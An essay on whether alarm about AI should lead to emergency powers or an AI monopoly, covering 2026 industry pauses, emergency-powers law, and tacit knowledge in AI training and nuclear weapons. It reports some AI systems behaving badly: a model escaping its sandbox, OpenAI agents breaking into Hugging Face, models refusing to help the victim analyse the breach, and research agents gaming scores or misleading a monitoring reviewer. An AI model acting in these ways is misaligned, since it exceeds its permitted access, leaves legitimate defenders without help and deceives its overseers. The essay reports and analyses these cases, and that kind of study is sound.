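The events of 2026 are a reasonable test of whether alarm about AI leads to sweeping powers, because the alarm came from inside the industry and was unusually loud. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced systems and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to help pace development. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, told members of Congress that perhaps a year remained.

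President Trump refused to slow AI development. Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026) reports that he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says that nobody can hold back its development. In early November he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

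Trump's choice of words may matter too. Writers like Yudkowsky use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that could kill everyone. Now that American agencies use the term for all AI, officials may find it harder to see a warning about superintelligence as a warning about a distinct danger. Trump's September order on the wording otherwise does very little. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order puts no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. The firm thinks that voluntary commitments like those in the White House accord can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

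The administration's new task force used stronger language in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by then. These steps are useful, but any company could still withdraw.

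On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

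Amodei also asked for a law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants it to require companies, among other things, to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, independent experts would work inside the companies, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reported that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails.

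Amodei's proposals would give a regulator considerable power, but through ordinary legislation that Congress could debate, amend and repeal. Aviation regulators can already ground planes, and few people regard that as an emergency power.

This evidence partly counts against O'Sullivan. He expected companies to use talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation, and two of the biggest were asking for it. However, Anthropic also set the terms of its own restraint. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, and its new shareholders have an obvious interest in how long any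 pause lasts. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but until someone else supervises the company, it will make that judgment itself.

By early December, the alarm had not produced sweeping powers in the United States. The warnings were only a securitizing move under the Copenhagen School's definition, because the president, the most important member of their audience, rejected them. AI is certainly politicized, but it is far from being treated as an emergency. The companies' own pauses might count as securitization under Floyd's definition, since the companies changed their behavior and cited the danger as the reason, but slowing their own work gave no one power over others.

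Events so far fit Sears's theory fairly well. The American government's most forceful act of the year, its June order to Anthropic, treated foreign access as the problem and did not stop the company from training a more powerful system. Appeals to humanity's survival have so far led to auditors, board committees and a diplomatic dialogue with China.

The alarm could still do political harm. None of Scott's other conditions was present at the time. Americans voted in midterm elections that November, companies could take the government to court, and the economy had not collapsed. If a visible disaster killed many people, the audience might change its mind within days, as it did over COVID-19. The government would then probably turn to whatever plan had already been proposed.

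### Whether the emergency is real and whether the powers are safe

An audience that accepted the claim of an emergency would still have to decide whether the proposed powers were safe, and being right about the danger would not help much. Whether the emergency is real depends mostly on facts about AI, such as how well alignment methods work on very capable systems, while the safety of the powers depends on facts about institutions, such as who could overrule the people in charge. A government can meet a real danger with powers that it later abuses, and careful officials can spend years guarding against a danger that never existed.

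*Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of Vietnam. The United States went to war there because its leaders regarded the spread of communism as a grave threat. Vietnam became communist anyway, and within about three decades the United States had won the Cold War. The threat was much smaller than it had seemed and did not justify the war.

Legal scholars and political scientists have good reasons to be wary of emergency powers even when a danger is real. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, considers whether to treat climate change as a security threat, and notes that securitization has a record of expanding executive power, suspending individual rights and increasing secrecy. The Copenhagen School generally regards securitization as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics, according to an introduction published by E-International Relations. The same worry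 applies when the aim is to protect humanity rather than a nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears by asking whether his approach would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

People often let their view of how the alarm about AI is used settle whether it is justified, or the reverse. O'Sullivan is so troubled by how companies use the alarm that he gives little attention to whether it might be justified. Somebody convinced that AI will kill everyone can make the opposite mistake and dismiss any concern about who holds the power as a distraction.

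### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation keeps the two questions apart. Let *d* be the fall in the probability of catastrophe that a plan would bring about, *m* the chance that it leads to permanent misrule, and *b* how bad that misrule would be compared with the catastrophe, which counts as 1. The plan is worth it if

*d* > *m* × *b*

For example, suppose a plan would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, a gain of 10 points. If it also carries a 15 percent chance of permanent misrule, and misrule would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the expected loss is 7.5 points. That is less than the gain, so the plan is worth it. If the chance of misrule is 25 percent, the expected loss is 12.5 points and the plan does more harm than good. The break-even chance of misrule is *d* ÷ *b*, which is 20 percent here. The table gives it for other cases.

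| Fall in catastrophe risk | Misrule a quarter as bad | Half as bad | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 points | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 40 points | Any chance | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The last column is for people who think that some permanent tyrannies would be worse than extinction.

The more likely people think a catastrophe is, the more risk of misrule they should accept from a plan to prevent it. Suppose a plan would halve the chance of catastrophe but might lead to misrule half as bad as the catastrophe itself. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent should accept at most a 2 percent chance of misrule, while someone who puts it at 80 percent should accept up to 80 percent. They could agree completely about the plan and about politics and still reach opposite conclusions. Whoever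 persuades the public about the size of the danger therefore also has a large say in how much power the public will tolerate.

The formula leaves out several things a government would have to consider. It should count only the chance of misrule that the plan adds. If there were already a 10 percent chance that some company or general would use AI to take power, a plan with a 25 percent chance of misrule would add 15 percentage points, and it would pass the test it failed above. The plan might also raise the risk it is meant to reduce, as Critch feared when he predicted that a team planning to disable its rivals would make them hurry. The formula also ignores ordinary harms, such as medicines that arrive late.

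The risk also grows the longer a plan lasts. If a plan has a 1 percent chance each year of turning into permanent misrule, the total chance is about 10 percent after ten years, passes the 20 percent break-even point after about 22 years, and reaches 26 percent after thirty. On these invented figures, a ten-year version of Plan A would be acceptable, but an agreement lasting several decades might not be, even if both were equally well run.

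Nobody can measure most of these inputs. AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no record for calculating how likely one is, and surveys of experts only collect their opinions. A plan's effect on that risk is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether governments cheat and how they use the time they gain. The chance of permanent misrule is also a guess, because no misrule has yet proved permanent, though history provides some evidence about how long governments keep emergency powers.

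How bad misrule would be compared with the emergency is a value judgment that data can't settle. People who expected to live under the regime would probably rate misrule as worse than people who expected to run it would. A planner who claims that the numbers favor emergency powers should therefore have to say whose rating the calculation used.

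## The practical knowledge that an AI monopoly would lose

Any estimate of how much a plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe assumes that the people running it would have the knowledge to carry it out. A consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI could probably hire many of the best engineers. But some of what people know about AI today comes from many groups working separately, and the consortium would be the only group doing the most advanced work.

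Scott's term metis fits the unwritten know-how of at least three groups. Engineers learn how to keep a large model's training from going wrong. Companies and their staff learn what a finished model does in a real office or hospital. Outside researchers discover faults that the developers missed. Applying the term to AI extends Scott's argument. A monopoly would also affect some of these groups much more than others.

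### Repairs during a training run

Developers rarely publish day-to-day records of training a model. Meta did so in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model built to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* describes a 114-page logbook about the on-call engineers who kept the run going between November 2021 and January 2022.

The run used 992 chips. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They removed more than 100 machines in all. Lockwood calculates that training was running only about 52 to 59 percent of the time.

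There were also problems with the model itself. Its error on its training text should have fallen gradually, but sometimes it shot up. The engineers found that they could usually recover by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They had noticed that two other measurements tended to go wrong at the same time as the error, so they looked for a copy from a point where both still seemed healthy. They also tried a different training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress and they switched back. They had planned to lower the learning rate in a straight line after a short warm-up, but they ended up changing it by hand several times.

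This is much like the way Scott's taxi drivers keep Paris moving by departing from the traffic code. But the engineers wrote down what they did, and other people could learn from it. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a later project that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips and had hardware problems almost every week. The team routinely kept four spare machines ready to replace any that failed, then restarted from one of the 360 copies of the model it saved during training.

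So some of this craft does turn into procedures, usually after somebody has struggled without them. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that full logbooks are still unusual. Leading companies now train far more capable models and publish much less about how they do it, so outsiders can't tell how much they still improvise.

### Copying the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a better test of how much unwritten knowledge matters, because several countries tried to build them from someone else's design. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) draws on interviews with American designers and the history of these attempts. It concludes that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work of inventing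 them.

In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. According to the version of the study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project, even though Stalin gave the work enormous priority. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work.

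Britain had plans for the atomic bomb, and more than twenty members of its mission had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their molds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British copy took five years and differed from the original.

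MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that the Soviet and British teams also had to produce their own plutonium, so the years they took do not measure the difficulty of design alone. Some of the designers they interviewed wanted nuclear testing to continue, which gave them a reason to stress the value of experience. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. By contrast, the second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, chose not to copy Los Alamos, and its first bomb failed so badly that the tower holding it was still standing afterwards. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. Missing know-how seems to slow newcomers considerably but not stop them.

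The British experience suggests that a consortium may acquire less know-how by hiring than it expects, because people who had worked on one part of a large project knew surprisingly little about the others. MAGIC would compartmentalize its scientists' work, which would limit what any of them could leak but also what they could teach each other.

### Four months behind

AI know-how seems to spread much faster than bomb-making did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of how capable models are. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between two OpenAI models from November and December 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated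 the lag at three months.

The gap is probably wider for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones, but warns that private tests may exaggerate it when testers run open models through outside companies that serve them badly. Even an eight-month lag would be far shorter than the four years that Khariton's team needed.

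A developer has several advantages over Khariton. It can rent the same kinds of chips as its competitors, read their published research and hire their former employees. It can also train on a better model's answers, which takes less skill than matching that model independently. The short lag is therefore good evidence that many teams can build models nearly as good as the best, but weaker evidence that each of them could advance the technology alone.

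The source of new ideas is harder to identify. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored only slightly below GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, which came out about five months earlier, but labels that figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5's score with less than a tenth of the compute. It may have done so through its own inventions, methods that other laboratories had published, or training on other models' answers. The estimates don't show which of these explains the result, so they don't show how many useful ideas the world would lose if a monopoly closed every other laboratory.

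### What users find out

People who use AI also learn things that its developers do not know. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that much of the knowledge in organizations is tacit, and that nobody has written it down in a form a model could learn from. The essay predicts that developers will have to work with each industry separately, and for complex tasks perhaps with each organization.

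Users also do things that testers never thought of. Microsoft evidently did not expect conversations with its early Bing chatbot to last more than a handful of turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in longer ones. Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it. Neither failure did great harm, and both look obvious in hindsight, but it took a large and varied public to find them.

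More testing before release would catch some of these problems, but the most valuable work is often the hardest to test. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. The essay argues that this is very weak evidence of whether it can practice law, because exams reward knowledge of the subject more than the skills lawyers use. A legal filing has no single correct answer, and competent lawyers may disagree about strategy. Someone who has dealt with a particular court for years may see that a draft is a bad idea without being able to turn that judgment into a test.

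A monopoly would still have users, probably billions of them, and could study their complaints, but it would lose what users learn by comparing suppliers. A lawyer who finds that one model invents cases can try another company's model and learn whether the fault is avoidable. If every model came from the same consortium, she might reasonably conclude that all AI behaves this way. The essay also notes that organizations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. A hospital or a foreign ministry would probably be even more reluctant to share it with a body controlled by several governments.

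### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer understands it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause and announced this the next day. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. By then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and its chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated.

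Hugging Face also needed a model to work out what had happened. The leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run without sending the attacker's data or any stolen passwords to anyone else.

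This is a single case, and a victim would have a good chance of noticing a break-in with or without a monopoly. OpenAI might also have traced the attack to its agents without help. But under a monopoly, Hugging Face would have had no independent model of similar ability to use, and might have had to ask the organization whose agents had attacked it for help with the investigation.

### Research on models that anyone can open

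Other faults are visible only to people who can examine a model's internal workings. This work, called interpretability, requires the model's weights, but a company that sells access through its own servers usually lets customers see only the answers.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they released OPT partly because restricted access had kept researchers from studying how and why large models work, and had held back progress on problems such as bias. They had a smaller version of this problem themselves when they tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. They could not reproduce its published results on one reading test, and could only suggest that OpenAI had run the test differently.

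Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky about pivotal acts in 2021, has warned that blocking open models could plausibly stall much of the progress on interpretability. He listed this among several ways the AI safety movement might accidentally do serious harm, and did not argue for it at length. Still, the warning is fair, especially for a monopoly whose purpose is safety, because the monopoly would be obstructing research that could show whether its own models were safe.

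A consortium could reply that researchers could still study the open models people have already downloaded, and that it could let some researchers examine newer models under supervision. This would preserve a good deal of practical knowledge. However, the old models would become less and less like the newer ones, and the consortium would decide who could examine and criticize those.

### When forgetting is the aim

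Many supporters of a monopoly or a ban would be glad if people forgot how to train powerful models, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings are encouraging for them. If these skills were lost, a secret project would have to rediscover them, perhaps through a long series of failures that inspectors or whistleblowers could notice.

AI would be harder to forget than the bomb, though. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that people can sometimes buy skill in the form of a machine, which they call "black boxing". Early weapons teams did huge calculations by hand, for instance, while later ones could buy a computer. Iraq, however, acquired a great deal of equipment for its nuclear program but lacked enough skilled people, and still had no bomb in 1991. An open-weight model is a more complete black box than anything Iraq bought, because it contains the results of its makers' skill, anyone can copy it exactly,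 and it would still run if every engineer who trained it retired.

People would also forget things that a ban's supporters want them to remember. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated in 1995 that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers, and said the number was falling fast. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories tried to train new scientists to look after weapons they could no longer test. Even deciding to use a new epoxy in an aging weapon could frighten a design team, because nobody could be sure the weapon would still work.

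A long halt to AI development could have the same effect. MIRI's proposed agreement might last for decades, and by the time its members resumed development, few of the people in charge might ever have trained a large model. They would be learning the craft just as mistakes were becoming most dangerous. A monopoly that kept building models would avoid this problem, but it would be continuing the work that frightened people.

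### Automated alignment researchers

A newer reply is that AI will soon do this kind of research itself, so a monopoly could copy expertise as easily as files. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

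For each problem, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the test data or copying a stronger model's behavior.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
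5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the others before starting again. This continued for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. Closing 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another therefore counted as 40 percent, and a method that left any test unimproved scored zero.

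The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on each, according to Anthropic's summary. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

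The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, against 20 percent for the average human proposal. But Anthropic also says Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

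In a more ambitious trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only the ten problems they were trying to fix, so the result does not show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall.

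Agents like these could plausibly learn much of the engineers' craft. They worked out training recipes by trial and error, as the OPT team did, and left a written account of each one. Training for half an hour on one chip is far simpler than a two-month run on 992 chips. But if agents learn to manage large runs too, a monopoly would depend less on hiring people with rare experience. So would a secret project, since Anthropic has published the code for running the agents. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will forget how to build advanced AI.

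The study gives much less reason to think that agents could replace outside critics. The agents could work on deception because people had already noticed it, defined it and written tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They suggest that a future system might build a test from a few examples, but somebody would still have to encounter those examples first.

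The agents also drew heavily on outside ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, but they ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly luck. Having a narrow range of ideas did not seem to hurt the agents, since their scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or declined slightly. But a monopoly that stopped other people from publishing would gradually run out of new literature for its agents to survey.

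Someone would also have to check the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, though a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the reviewer may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. The researchers expect that more determined cheating could be harder to catch.

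### Hiring engineers and keeping critics

A monopoly could absorb most of the engineering craft if it hired whole teams and let them talk to each other. It could also learn a fair amount from users if they trusted it with their problems. But it could not get independent criticism by hiring critics, because an employee answers to a manager and may lose her access to the models if she publishes something embarrassing.

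The consortium's founders could protect some of this independence in its charter. They could require it to release the weights of its older models, give outside researchers a legal right to examine the current ones, and let those researchers publish their findings without asking permission. They could also split the work between two rival laboratories, as the United States did with Los Alamos and Livermore. On the four-feature scale, these rules would probably lower MAGIC's grade for sidelined local actors from strong to partial. But published weights can't be recalled, and each outsider with access to the current models adds to the risk of a leak, so a consortium founded out of fear of AI's spread would have strong reasons to refuse both.

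## Whether a narrow, one-off mandate escapes the pattern

A consortium needs outside critics because it would go on building AI for years. Someone who only wanted to stop dangerous AI once and then leave everybody alone could reply that most of Scott's argument does not apply to them. They have no picture of a good society to impose, and they need little local knowledge. Afterwards, people can live as before, except that they can't build one kind of machine. In the discussion of Critch's second post, Bensinger compared a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock. This differs from Nyerere's plan for villages, which he thought was a package that nobody could split up.

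### Four ways of being narrow

A mandate can be narrow in at least four ways. It can cover a single task (scope), end soon (duration), affect few of the things people do (area of life), or leave the authority little to decide for itself (discretion).

One American order was narrow in all four ways. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended a single federal law, on the wages contractors must pay, in a limited part of the country. He revoked the order eight weeks later, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

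Other mandates are narrow in some ways and very broad in others. Burning the world's GPUs is a single task that might take one night, but it would disrupt much of the economy. A Roman dictator could serve for only six months. The Yale legal scholar Bruce Ackerman reports in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that none of about ninety dictators in three centuries broke this limit, but each had the power of life and death while he served. MIRI's draft treaty has one aim, preventing superintelligence, yet its agency could decide which projects above the limits to allow. A supporter who shows that a plan has only one task still has to argue separately for the other three kinds of narrowness.

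### Chips that somebody can replace

Duration is the hardest to secure, because a shutdown does not last by itself. If a team destroys the world's AI chips, the factories can make more, and even if it destroys the factories too, engineers will still remember how they worked. A law against the chips works only while governments enforce it. How long rebuilding would take is very uncertain, but the Soviet Union needed only four years to copy the atomic bomb, and its scientists had never built one.

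Under Arbital's definition, a pivotal act must make a difference that still matters a billion years later. A three-year shutdown would qualify only if people used the three years to solve alignment or to set up something more lasting. Marsh thinks sabotaging rivals gains much less time than making a deal with them, and that sabotage could plausibly start a world war.

Bensinger's preferred plan avoids the problem by having emulated thinkers watch AI projects, and intervene, for as long as anyone might build something dangerous. This makes the plan closer to a permanent police force than to a single act.

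Suppose a coalition destroys or locks up all AI chips when training a dangerous system takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Someone starting again would need about 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

chips needed ≈ 3,200 ÷ *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

The table uses 3 for a world where research continues at roughly its recent pace, and 1.3, a guess, for one where it nearly stops.

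| Time after the shutdown | Chips needed if research nearly stops | Chips needed if research continues | What must exist by then | Which features return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,500 | 1,100 | A count of surviving chips, inspectors in the factories, and somebody who can stop a factory that breaks the rules | Imposed legibility and concentrated authority |
| Five years | 860 | 13 | Rules for small clusters or for research, and support from leaders who did not make the original decision | Sidelined local actors, as the rules reach universities and small firms |
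| Ten years | 230 | One, for about three weeks | A safe way to build advanced AI and someone to certify it, or else checks on ordinary offices and homes | A master plan for what comes next, or much stronger versions of the other three |

Authority is the first part of the pattern to return. A factory that resumed production two months later could undo the shutdown, so somebody would need the power to close that factory and to keep that power afterwards.

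After ten years, one column of chip numbers gives 230 chips, which would still fill a room that inspectors might find, and the other gives a single chip, which could sit under a desk. The larger number assumes that hardly anyone is looking for better algorithms, and the coalition could ensure this only by controlling research. It must therefore either restrict what people study to keep its hardware rules narrow, or leave researchers alone and inspect more and more machines.

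The later requirements wouldn't matter if researchers solved alignment within two or three years. They might, and a long shutdown would give them more time to try. But nobody knows how long the work will take, so a planner who promises a short mandate can't be sure of keeping that promise.

### Whether temporary powers end

Governments have often taken powers they called temporary, and the United States has a law meant to make such powers expire. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, according to an article by Becky Little for History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in 1933 to deal with a banking crisis. Congress responded to the committee's findings with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four.

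Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number now in force at 48. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. President Trump extended it into a 48th year on 3 November 2026 because, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981.

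This emergency is unusual only in its age. The Brennan Center lists 65 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and 1 May 2020, and presidents had renewed 30 of them in the year to June 2026. Presidents have kept renewing one about a development fund for Iraq, even though the emergency's substantive provisions ended in 2014. An expiry date also does little if officials treat missing it as a clerical error. Another emergency about Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the president renewed it anyway.

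The Act originally gave Congress a stronger check, the power to end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

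Most declared emergencies only freeze foreigners' property or restrict trade, so the number of emergencies exaggerates the danger to most Americans. Some also end, as the one for COVID-19 did when Congress ended it in April 2023, about three years after it began. But US law has never defined "emergency", and a president who declares one can draw on about 150 legal powers, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

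Trump's energy emergency shows what this discretion allows. On his first day back in office in 2025, he declared that the country was producing too little energy. Agencies then used the declaration to keep coal plants open, while the administration tried to block wind power. Diamond, who works for an environmental law organization and opposes these policies, says the president extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Trump also used the emergency to waive limits on how he may direct investment in American industry under the Defense Production Act. The waiver legally required only that a national emergency exist. A president who wanted to build Aschenbrenner's project might rely on the same Act, and under this waiver the emergency would not have to be about AI.

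Courts have been better at enforcing the limits of emergency powers than at asking whether an emergency exists. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs in February 2026 because the emergency law he had cited did not give him the power to impose them, but judges often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question. An AI law should therefore list the permitted actions as exactly as possible, so that judges can enforce its limits.

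The United States could be a special case, but in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024) examined 850 emergencies across the world to see how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. A fair share did so very quickly. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power in an emergency took longer, and some countries may never have fully recovered. This supports the defenders of a narrow mandate on one point, because it suggests that granting fewer powers at the start makes it easier to return to normal.

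But written limits do not always hold. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13 percent, and autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their constitutions. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Permissive emergency rules raised the risk. Surprisingly, so did a better rule of law, perhaps because countries with stronger legal systems had more rules to break. A coalition of democracies therefore can't assume that its members will keep to the terms when they are frightened.

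These findings are correlations between countries, and none concerns an international agency. They agree with the comparison of France and Israel in *Permanent Emergency*, which concludes that the hard part is making an emergency end. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding, and its parliament can renew it each year by a simple majority. Germany does somewhat better because it has four separate kinds of emergency and no general one.

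### Making each renewal harder

The American expiry date is weak mainly because the person who holds the power can renew it alone. Ackerman designed a stricter rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001:

1. The executive can act alone for one week, or for two at most if the legislature is not sitting.
2. A simple majority of legislators can then approve the emergency for two or three months.
3. A further two months requires 60 percent.
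4. The next two months require 70 percent.
5. Every later extension of two months requires 80 percent.

The repeated votes would remind people that the powers were temporary. A government that expected to need its opponents' votes would also have a reason to use its powers mildly. Legislators who had voted for the emergency during the first panic could vote against it later without looking weak. Because the government would be tempted to hide its mistakes from legislators, Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees.

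The rule suits terrorism better than AI. Ackerman expected terrorist attacks to cause panic without threatening the state's existence, so a legislature that ended an emergency too early could usually declare another. Supporters of an AI ban think ending it too early could kill everyone.

A ten-year ban would need 60 votes at two-month intervals, 57 of which would require 80 percent support. If each of those 57 had a 99 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them passed would be 0.99<sup>57</sup>, or about 56 percent. If each had a 95 percent chance, it would fall to about 5 percent. With yearly votes, only seven would require 80 percent support, and the chance that all seven passed, at 95 percent each, would be about 70 percent. Ackerman might not mind such a change, since he wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the particular details.

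Governments might do better still to treat different powers differently, as Germany does. They could put the basic limit on large training runs into an ordinary law or treaty that stayed in force until repealed, and apply rising majorities only to exceptional powers, such as tracking researchers, searching small businesses or attacking a data center. A minority could then end the most dangerous powers without also letting everyone resume training.

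### Separate bodies and a restricted AI

Dividing the work would also make the powers harder to abuse. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may find it irresistible to exploit or invent crises. Rome guarded against this by barring the official who appointed a dictator from choosing himself. An AI treaty could likewise have one body look for secret projects and another decide what to do about them, and forbid both to build AI. Inspectors would then gain no power by exaggerating the danger.

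The main drawback is delay, which could matter a great deal if a secret project were weeks from finishing. Governments in a hurry may also ignore the second body. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. The requirement may not have caused this, but it did not guarantee that governments would comply.

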